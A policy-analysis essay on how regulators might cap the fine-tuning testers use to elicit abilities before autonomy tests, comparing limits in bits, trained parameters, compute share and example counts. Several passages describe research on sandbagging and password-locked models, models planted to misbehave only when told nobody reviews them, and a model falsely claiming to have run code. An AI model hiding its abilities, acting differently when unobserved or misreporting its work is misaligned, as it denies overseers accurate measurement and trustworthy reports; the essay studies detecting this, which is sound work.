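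*Bits That Count* extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. It doesn't test long tasks that use tools. The clearest results also come from models that researchers already know, from other evidence, either have or lack the ability. No such evidence exists for a model that has most of the sub-skills for a task but has never chained them, so nobody can check whether the number of bits correctly classifies its fine-tuning as elicitation or teaching.

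An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025), counted trained parameters instead of bits. It trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's score this recovered. If the pretrained model scores 30% and the fully fine-tuned model scores 70%, recovering half the gap means scoring 50%. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. By comparison, the low-rank adapter described earlier has about 262,000 parameters for a single block of weights.

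A logistic (S-shaped) curve describes how the share of the gap recovered rises with the number of trained parameters. The reported figures suggest that the curve is a function of the logarithm of that number. For instance, if 100 parameters recovered half the gap and 10,000 recovered 95%, such a curve would put 1,000 parameters at about 81% and 100,000 at about 99%. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and it also held when models had more compute to answer with. But the curve is smooth, so its shape doesn't mark a number of parameters at which elicitation stops and teaching starts, and the paper claims only a potential route to telling them apart.

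A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) fine-tuned a tiny pretrained language model to tell positive from negative sentences. The midpoint between failing and succeeding came at about 1,800 to 2,600 trained numbers, or 0.43–0.62% of the 413,314 weights being adjusted. Two small networks trained from scratch needed 14–32%. Prior training evidently reduces how much a model has to change, although the paper warns against applying a result from one tiny model and one task to large language models.

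### A cap in bits

A cap in bits would treat the two invented models roughly as a regulator would want. With a cap of 100 bits, the first would make its full improvement, while the second would reach the cap after about 365 examples, with a little over a third of its improvement. A limit on the number of examples couldn't separate the models, since both could use the same thousand. Examples also differ in how much information they contain. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a researcher who works on password-locked models said that a multiple-choice example gives a model basically one token of information, far less than a worked solution in mathematics.

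The main difficulty is that EDL depends on how the tester trains the model. If the tester of the second model chooses a learning rate so low that progress takes ten times as many examples, EDL rises from 750 to about 7,500 bits, although the model ends up no better. EDL also rises when improvement is delayed. If a model's loss stays at 2.0 for 900 examples and drops to 0.5 after the next one, each of the 901 examples counts as 1.5 bits above the final level. EDL is then about 1,350 bits, even if the last example alone caused the drop.

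*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* calls the measure's dependence on the training method "not a defect but a feature", because methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. It recommends keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks, or varying it deliberately. This works well for researchers but less well for regulators, since a fixed method may suit one developer's model and work badly on another's. A low reading is also stronger evidence than a high one. If any method gives a large improvement for a few bits, the model probably had most of the ability already. If a method needs many bits, the model may have lacked the ability or the tester may have trained it badly, and only a better attempt would show which.

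EDL also requires test questions from the same source as the training data. METR's protocol separates practice tasks from test tasks, so EDL on the practice tasks would not directly measure what the model learned about the test. An average can also hide a rare skill. If fine-tuning saves 5 bits per question on 1% of the questions, it lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. The paper itself warns that a low EDL doesn't rule out a large improvement on some subset. In a test for dangerous abilities, that subset may matter most.

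A tester knows the final loss only when training stops, but the paper notes that EDL can be computed at any point during a run by treating the current model as the final one. This helps when learning is gradual. In the example with the sudden drop, however, EDL would be zero after 900 examples and about 1,350 bits one example later, so the tester would get no warning before breaking a 100-bit cap. The tester could discard the run and start again with less data, but would already have seen the result. The paper leaves open whether early readings can predict how far a model will eventually improve.

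EDL also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. It assumes Alice has a list of known answers to send, so a cap in bits wouldn't count any reinforcement learning the tester did. For now, EDL is more useful as a figure that testers report alongside the score and training method than as a legal limit.

### A cap in trained parameters

A limit on trained parameters avoids some of these problems. The tester can set the number before the run, and an inspector can check it by comparing the weights before and after. The limit also roughly caps how much the model can learn. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, while Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate 2 bits for factual knowledge. At those rates, 10,000 trained parameters could hold 20,000 to 36,000 bits, or roughly a page of plain text. Both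 estimates describe whole models, so they may be quite inaccurate for a small random selection of weights.

A page of text is very little information compared with a general skill at operating computers, but it is more than enough to hold a single fact. The 20-digit code that no amount of sampling would recover takes only about 66 bits, so a cap that allows fine-tuning to elicit a broad ability also allows it to teach something small and specific.

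Parameters also separate the two kinds of learning less sharply than bits do. The preview of the companion paper's results gives thresholds above which a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. The preview gives no theoretical explanation for these values. At these thresholds, the first invented model would need 15 to 150 parameters for its 1.5 bits, and the second would need up to about 750 parameters for its 750 bits. The 500-fold difference in bits would shrink to a fiftyfold or smaller difference in parameters.

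Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether limiting the number of trained parameters can separate behaviour a model already had from behaviour that fine-tuning teaches it, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They studied tendencies rather than abilities. All the models could produce the behaviour, and the researchers tested whether a model already did so in circumstances an auditor might not think to try. They built five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that misbehaved only when told in the instructions that nobody would review the responses. One version left out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten ways of provoking the models with prompts and planted text failed to distinguish them from well-behaved controls.

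Kane and colleagues then trained each model for 100 steps on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour being tested, updating only a random share of the trainable parameters. When they updated 5%, every model with a hidden behaviour took it up more readily than its control did. Updating too few parameters taught neither model anything, and updating too many closed the gap between them because the control learned the behaviour too. The gap was usually widest when 3–10% of the parameters were updated, but for a model that left tasks unfinished it was widest at 10–50%.

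The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters on examples of this behaviour brought it to 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model.

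These results support the idea behind a parameter cap, since a tight limit allowed fine-tuning to bring out what the model already had but not to teach it something new. They also make it hard to choose a number for the cap. For expressions of distress by Google's Gemma3-27b-it, Kane and colleagues found that the model needed 15–25% of the adapter in one comparison but only 5% in another. Adapters for models of this size usually have tens of millions of parameters, so even 5% would be far more than the 10 to 100 parameters that Donoway and colleagues found could recover half of a performance gap. The experiments measure different things and train differently, and a model can partly make up for fewer trainable parameters with more training steps. A cap on parameters therefore means little without a limit on steps. The method also has no established rates of false alarms or misses, which a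 regulator would need before basing a legal classification on it.

The choice of which parameters to train also matters, and training fewer may elicit more. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a method that updates far fewer parameters, using models that hold back on tests. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the smaller method did better with four examples than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. On a Qwen model given four examples, full fine-tuning averaged 77% on a set of science questions, with a spread of 32 percentage points across five trials. The smaller method averaged 89%, with a spread of 3 points.

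A rule would also have to define a trained parameter. In the experiment on the tiny language model, each trained number shifted many weights through a fixed random pattern, so about 2,000 trained numbers could alter more than 400,000 weights. Counting altered weights would give a total about 200 times higher than counting trained numbers. The count of trained numbers is closer to a measure of how much the model learns, because the random pattern carries no information about the task. However, a tester could design a pattern that does carry such information, and this count would miss it.

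Limited-parameter training may work better with a control model than with a fixed cap. A tester could train the model and a similar one believed to lack the ability, using the same data, number of steps and share of parameters, and see whether the first improves much sooner. The tester would then not need a single cap that suits every model. However, the control would have to really lack the ability, and for the most capable model yet built, the available controls would mostly be weaker models, which may learn everything more slowly.

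## Limits set as a share of training compute

A limit on compute share caps the compute used for fine-tuning as a fraction of the compute used to train the original model. It is easier to administer than a limit on bits or trained parameters because developers plan large training runs in FLOP, some laws already use FLOP to decide which models they cover, and a tester can work out how much compute a fine-tuning run will use before starting it.

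Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters (N) on 10 trillion tokens (D) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. A cap of 1% would allow the tester 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to fine-tune all the weights on 100 billion tokens. That is 1% of the pretraining tokens, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations. If a record of an agent repairing a server is 10,000 tokens long, the tester could use 10 million such records.

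### Four figures written for different purposes

Anthropic (2023) introduced the 1% figure in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the company's safeguards to what its models could do. A model needed the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic counted both what the model could do immediately and what it could do after post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, tools, prompts and scaffolding, using the best techniques the company knew at the time.

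Anthropic looked beyond the model as trained mainly because the model could be stolen. Training it to refuse harmful requests would be little protection, because a thief could "almost certainly" undo that training within the 1% limit. The classification was therefore meant to reflect the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. The policy doesn't explain why the limit is 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%.

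The clause capped fine-tuning compute only indirectly. For the autonomy test, Anthropic instructed testers to use the best techniques they knew and to train the model on tasks similar, but not identical, to the test tasks. These instructions did not prohibit using 2% of training compute, but a model that passed only after such a run would not have met the definition.

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the old rule in its list of changes as "using 1% of compute for elicitation". The original rule referred to cost rather than compute, and the later wording sounds more like an amount testers should use than a ceiling. The company made the change because specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Under the new rule, Anthropic had to show that researchers with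 enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. At a minimum, the researchers would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

The 1% clause lasted about thirteen months, and Anthropic has not restored it. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, sets no compute share for elicitation and mentions the 1% only in its list of past changes.

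The 15% figure comes from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), which addresses a different problem. Executive Order 14110 required US developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have pretrained a model with less compute than the threshold and made up the difference in a long fine-tuning run. Counting all fine-tuning would have closed this loophole, but it would have meant tracking a huge number of harmless projects. When the paper was written, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or in several added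 together.

According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission treats this threshold as an indicative criterion. It applies only to these downstream modifiers and has no bearing on how the original developer tests its own model.

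California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set its fine-tuning threshold as a fixed amount of compute instead of a share. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as a separate covered model. That fine-tuning threshold is about 30% of the training compute of an original model just above 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

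| Origin | Figure | What it decides | Status | Fine-tuning tokens for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1% of training cost | Which models need stricter safeguards | Dropped in 2024 | 100 billion |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15% of training compute | When fine-tuning counts towards a reporting threshold | Proposal | 1.5 trillion |
| European Commission | One third of training compute | When a modifier takes on a provider's duties | In use | 3.3 trillion |
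| SB 1047 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | When a fine-tuned model counts as a new covered model | Vetoed in 2024 | 50 trillion |

The token counts treat Anthropic's cost figure as compute. SB 1047 would not have covered the example model, and the bill's figure comes to five times the model's pretraining compute. The three larger figures all concern when a fine-tuned model has changed enough for the law to treat it differently. Only Anthropic's was about what someone could elicit from an existing model, so the four figures are not a range of expert opinion on where elicitation ends.

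### How the 15% was derived

The 15% figure has the most explicit calculation of the four. Pistillo and Villalobos want to count fine-tuning once there is enough of it to give a model new general capabilities, and they treat the smallest detectable improvement as the sign of this. They measure improvement by test loss, the model's average loss on text it didn't train on. Using data from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, they estimate that test loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, so a fall of 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

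They then assume that loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. To multiply the loss by 0.98, a developer has to multiply the compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4%. They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The threshold depends on how precisely researchers can measure loss. If the standard deviation were 0.5%, they could detect a fall of 1%, and the same formula would give a threshold of about 7%. More precise measurement would therefore halve the threshold without changing how fine-tuning affects models.

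There is also a problem with the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is a floor that remains however large the model and its training data become. The exponent of 0.15 describes only the part of the loss above this floor, and only when the developer enlarges the model and the data together. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so further training on general text can reduce only the last term.

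For the example model, the three terms are 1.69, 0.074 and 0.094, which add up to about 1.858. Training on 15% more tokens would lower the loss by about 0.004, or 0.2%, far too little to detect by Pistillo and Villalobos's standard. A 2% fall would take about six times the original number of tokens, or roughly 500% more compute. The constants are uncertain for a run this much larger than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues studied, but probably not by enough to make the 14.4% figure correct.

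A 500% cap on fine-tuning before an autonomy test would be too high. The figure comes out so high because general test loss is a poor measure of what a tester might teach a model. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a loophole in which a developer continues training on general-purpose data, and general loss is a sensible measure in that case. A tester instead trains on a narrow set of practice tasks, which can greatly improve the model at those tasks while barely changing its average loss on ordinary text, or even making it slightly worse.

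Their paper contains some evidence of this. It compares the test scores of three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, with those of the models they started from. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute in every case, but it could still make a large difference on narrow tasks. The most useful example is Minerva, which Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started from Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had been trained on 780 billion tokens, and trained it on about 26 billion more, mostly from mathematical and scientific text. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 8.8% to 33.6%, with about 3% more compute.

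Some of Minerva's gain was presumably elicitation, since PaLM had already seen some mathematics. But training on billions of tokens of specialist text would also have taught the model a lot. A cap of 15% of training compute would have allowed more than four times the compute this run used.

### The assumptions behind a compute share

The argument for using a compute share in an autonomy test depends on three assumptions: eliciting an ability takes little compute compared with pretraining, teaching one takes a lot, and both amounts grow in proportion to pretraining compute. If all three held, a single percentage would allow elicitation and prevent teaching in models of every size.

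#### Elicitation is usually cheap

Most of the evidence supports this assumption. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The experiments described earlier, in which a few bits or a few dozen trained parameters recovered much of a model's performance, also support it.

Even reinforcement learning fits within a 1% cap if it doesn't take too many attempts. Suppose the example model makes attempts of 100,000 tokens each and the tester trains on all of them. Generating an attempt and training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per attempt. The cap would therefore allow about 750,000 attempts.

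Longer runs can exceed a 1% cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning for about 101,000 GPU-hours, or about 3.6% of the 2.8 million it had used to train the starting model, DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 16% to more than 70%. A 1% cap would have ended the run a little over a quarter of the way through. If Yue and colleagues are right that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, much of this gain was elicitation, and a tester bound by the cap would have reported an ability well below what the model could show.

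A generous compute limit doesn't ensure that testers use even simple elicitation techniques. According to Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy (2026), a review in October 2024 found that some evaluations under the original policy had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. These techniques require no training. However, Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

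The limit also depends on whether the cap applies to compute or money. The 2023 policy values eight hours of an expert's work at roughly $1,000. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at about $100 million, and at the same price per FLOP the example model would cost $6 million. A 1% cap on cost would be $60,000, enough for experts to record 60 day-long tasks, with nothing left over for training. A 1% cap on compute would allow training on 10 million such records, if somebody else had paid for them. Anthropic's original clause referred to cost, so a regulator who applied the same number to compute would adopt a very different limit.

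#### Teaching is often cheap too

Pretraining takes a lot of compute because it gives a model broad general ability, but teaching a narrow ability can take much less. Under a 1% cap, a tester could train the example model a hundred times over on the billion tokens of virology papers mentioned earlier.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to compare the value of such improvements. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement on a given task. If a fine-tuned model scores 60%, and reaching 60% without fine-tuning would have taken five times as much training compute, the gain is 5.

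"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews published work on tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. It expresses each technique's gain as the multiple of training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques gave a gain above 5, and some gave more than 20. A technique that gives a gain of 5 for 1% of the original compute provides the same benefit as 400% more pretraining, with one four-hundredth of the additional compute.

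These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues estimated them from other people's results on models that are now old, and many of the techniques involved no fine-tuning. The gain also varies from task to task. It measures the size of an improvement but not its source, so merely learning a test's answer format could count as a very large gain.

More recent estimates suggest that such gains continued to accumulate. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3 each year. It put the factor at 4.2 for larger training runs and 2.8 for more efficient algorithms. DeepSeek's run is more direct evidence that a few percent of extra compute can greatly raise a model's score on hard problems.

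The most striking challenge to a compute cap is UL2R, a training method that Tay and colleagues at Google described in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022). PaLM had learned only to predict the next token from the text before it. Tay and colleagues trained it a little longer on a mixture of exercises, some of which had it fill in missing stretches of text. With about 0.1% more compute, the largest version matched the performance that ordinary training had needed about twice the compute to reach. A report by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the extra compute at 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute. Pistillo and Villalobos quote that report in a footnote, and they acknowledge there may be exceptions to their rule that a small amount of fine-tuning has little effect on a model's capabilities.

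UL2R is hard to classify as either elicitation or teaching. Tay and colleagues used no new sources of data, so the model gained no new body of facts, and one could argue that the extra training helped it use what it had already learned. But it also learned to fill gaps in the middle of a text, which its original training never required. Either way, the extra training improved the model about as much as doubling its original compute would have, and used less than a hundredth of the compute that Pistillo and Villalobos would allow before fine-tuning counts.

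A cap of 1%, or even 0.1%, of training compute prevents a tester from rebuilding the model's general knowledge, which few testers would attempt anyway, but it still leaves room to teach narrower skills. For an autonomy test, the cap's usefulness depends on whether long-task ability is broad and takes a lot of compute to teach, or narrow and takes little. It is probably a mix, because a model needs wide knowledge to deal with unexpected problems, but habits such as checking a command's output and trying another approach after a failure may take far fewer than 100 billion tokens to teach. Nobody seems to have measured how much compute this takes for a model that lacks those habits.

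#### The costs don't grow in step

A single percentage suits models of every size only if the compute needed for elicitation grows as fast as pretraining compute, and there is little reason to expect that. Suppose 10 million tokens of fine-tuning data, one millionth of the example model's pretraining data, are enough to elicit some ability. Its developer then trains a successor with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens, using 100 times the compute. If the same fine-tuning data still works, it now equals one ten-millionth of pretraining, while a 1% cap has grown from 100 billion tokens to a trillion. Larger models often learn from fewer examples, which would widen the gap between what the cap allows and what elicitation requires.

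Models trained with the same compute can also be allowed very different amounts of fine-tuning data. A developer could also use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. One percent of that compute would allow fine-tuning on a trillion tokens, ten times as many as for the model with 100 billion parameters. There is no obvious reason why the smaller model should need ten times as many examples.

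A share of training compute is also a poor estimate of what an outsider might do. One percent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, and one percent of a $1 billion run is $10 million, but a thief doesn't have more money because the developer spent more. Anthropic's later rule avoids this problem by starting from the resources of realistic attackers. A fixed number of FLOP, as in SB 1047, also wouldn't rise with the developer's spending. But training a larger model takes more compute per token, so a fixed limit allows fewer examples for elicitation as models grow.

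The evidence therefore supports only a limited use of the compute share. A high limit, such as 15%, can help identify a developer that is retraining a model and calling it fine-tuning. A low limit would still permit most elicitation by imitation, but it could cut short useful reinforcement learning and still let testers teach narrow skills, and no single percentage avoids both problems.

### What belongs in the denominator

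A limit set as a percentage of training compute depends on what counts as training the original model. This mattered little when pretraining used nearly all the compute, but developers now use much more for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for all of R1's training, or about 5% of what it had used for DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, it reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. In July 2025, xAI said that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". Few developers publish a breakdown, and these reports mix GPU-hours, costs and a loose description, so they are better evidence that the share is growing than of its typical size.

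If the developer of the example model had spent another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning, counting that compute toward the total would double a 1% cap to 200 billion tokens. A developer who has used that much compute to train a model to work as an agent has probably already brought out most of its autonomy, which leaves the tester much less to elicit. A cap matters more for a model whose developer stopped at pretraining or trained it only to hold conversations.

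Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model generated, can have a larger effect. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters wrote all 10 trillion of the example model's pretraining tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the text would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times as much as training on it. If the regulator counts that compute, the total rises to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a 1% cap allows about 430 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

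The AI Act counts fine-tuning toward a model's cumulative training compute. One of its recitals, which explain how to read the articles, lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that count. Pistillo and Villalobos note that it remains unclear whether every small amount of fine-tuning counts. Executive Order 14110 didn't address the question.

Training compute is also harder to count when a developer builds on an earlier model. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs, or started from existing weights, benefits from compute that doesn't appear in its own total. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, proposed using "adjusted compute", the amount a developer would need to reach the same performance from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer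 has reused a model. With a tenfold adjustment, the 1% cap for the example model would rise to a trillion tokens. But adjusted compute is hypothetical, and experts could reasonably give very different estimates of it.

A regulator setting a cap on fine-tuning before a test can't simply reuse the definition of training compute from a law with a compute threshold, such as the AI Act. Counting more compute is the cautious choice in such a law because it brings more models within the rules, but it would loosen the fine-tuning cap by giving the tester a larger allowance, and with it more room to teach the model something new.

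An outside tester may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since many developers don't disclose it. The Commission's guidelines set a fallback limit for modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the figure. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the Act treats the original model as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The example model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so if the Commission hadn't classed it as a systemic risk on other grounds, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of its training compute. Not knowing the original figure would lower the limit by a factor of 60. A rule for autonomy tests would have to make developers state the figure before testing begins, with pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data listed separately.

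## Limits set as a number of examples

A tester can apply a limit on the number of training examples without knowing how much compute the developer used. The best guide to how many examples to allow is research on fine-tuning models with small datasets.

The limit assumes that a few demonstrations can show a model what somebody wants, such as a full solution instead of a quick guess, but can teach it little new knowledge. If fifty examples greatly improve a model, it probably had most of the ability already. This is plausible for knowledge that comes in many separate parts, like the software tool with 1,000 commands, since fifty examples could teach at most 5% of them. It is less plausible when an ability depends on a single trick, because one example could show the whole trick.

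### Hidden abilities that researchers planted

Researchers can test half the premise cleanly with password-locked models, because they hid the ability themselves and know it is there. *Password-locked models*, an early post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying these models: to see how well capability tests work on models that "aren't trying", and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

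In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained open models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The trained models did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then fine-tuned them without using the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

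On tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving competition mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations, presumably because each answer is only one letter. The researchers trained the model on the same demonstrations many times, which worked better than a few passes.

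Training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. In a task about explaining mistakes in code, even correct demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. A tester could use all the allowed examples, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. This is most likely when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

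Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases without good demonstrations. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked behaviour imitated a 1-billion-parameter model, because the model hardly ever produced a correct answer that training could reward.

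These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the hidden ability shortly before hiding it, so it may have been unusually easy to elicit. They also locked some tiny models from the beginning of training instead of at the end, and those needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training. A password lock hides only abilities that some prompt could bring out, while an autonomy test also has to cover abilities that no prompt can bring out.

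In *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested a tougher lock that added circuit-breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen material. Prompting alone could still restore the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked against this lock on a coding task. They recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it. Imitation has since become the most widely adopted way to elicit hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*.

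A limit on fine-tuning examples would not cover every method that learns from examples. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's internal activity, using about 40 pairs of recordings. In each pair, one recording shows the model holding back and the other shows it answering properly. The method therefore needs a situation in which the model already answers properly, and a tester may not have one if the ability is well hidden.

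### Large gains from very small datasets

The password experiments show that a few good examples are often enough to elicit an ability the model already has. A regulator needs the converse, that if a few examples were enough, the model already had the ability. Three results from 2025 seem to support this, though each is open to another reading.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and raised its score from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two starting scores differ by about three problems out of 30, but the gains are still too large to dismiss as noise.

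Both teams think the examples activated reasoning that the model had picked up in pretraining. The best evidence is Ye and colleagues' comparison with an older Qwen model of the same size and design, whose pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, the older model scored only 10.0% on the AIME, so the examples evidently relied on something it mostly lacked. The s1 examples also seem unlikely to have worked by supplying correct answers, since an automated grader judged only 53.6% of them correct.

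However, stronger reasoning models wrote the s1 solutions and many of the LIMO ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitating such a model does add ability, although the models they studied had learned from far more examples. Settling whether that happened here would require giving the original model hundreds of attempts at the same problems. Muennighoff and colleagues came close to this by taking the original model's most common answer out of 64 attempts, which didn't match the fine-tuned model's performance. But a majority vote misses right answers that are rare, so this result doesn't show that the original model never found them. The examples may have taught the model a habit, such as checking its work and starting again, that lets it use mathematics it already knew.

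Muennighoff and colleagues also reported that their s1 model did better the longer it reasoned. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes this pattern mainly to cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the score, and finds the same pattern in models without such fine-tuning. This criticism doesn't affect the gain from the 1,000 examples.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, already specialised in mathematics, on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including the sail problem, gave 75.2%.

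The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, which was to find the cube root of 2,048. The official answer was even slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. The example supplied only the question and the answer to check against, and everything else came from the model's own attempts. The result is therefore much better evidence of elicitation than a similar result from training on a stronger model's solutions would be.

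It is less clear what the training elicited. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding varied output for 20 steps, with no signal about which answers were right, raised the score to 63.4%, or 27 of the 38 points gained. Training on the sail problem with the wrong answer "4" still gave 57.0%. They think much of the gain from some examples, and from the full training set, comes from fixing the format of the answers, though the sail problem improved the model beyond that. The effect also depends on the model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same problem rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%. So part of the Qwen model's large gain probably reflects how badly the original model presented answers it could already produce.

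### A model that never had the knowledge

Testing the other half of the premise requires a model that lacks the ability, and researchers can rarely be sure of that with an ordinary model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made such models by filtering documents related to dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, but their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

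The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 24,000 scientific documents on the filtered topics. They went through the documents twice, which took 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted the fine-tuning throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining, which suppress knowledge the model already has, typically fail within a few hundred steps. The premise predicts this difference, which is more than tenfold.

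A limit of 1,000 examples would therefore have separated these two kinds of model fairly well. A 1% compute share would have worked less well, because it would allow 5.5 billion tokens for a model of this size, 18 times as many as the researchers used. The experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would have withstood that much training.

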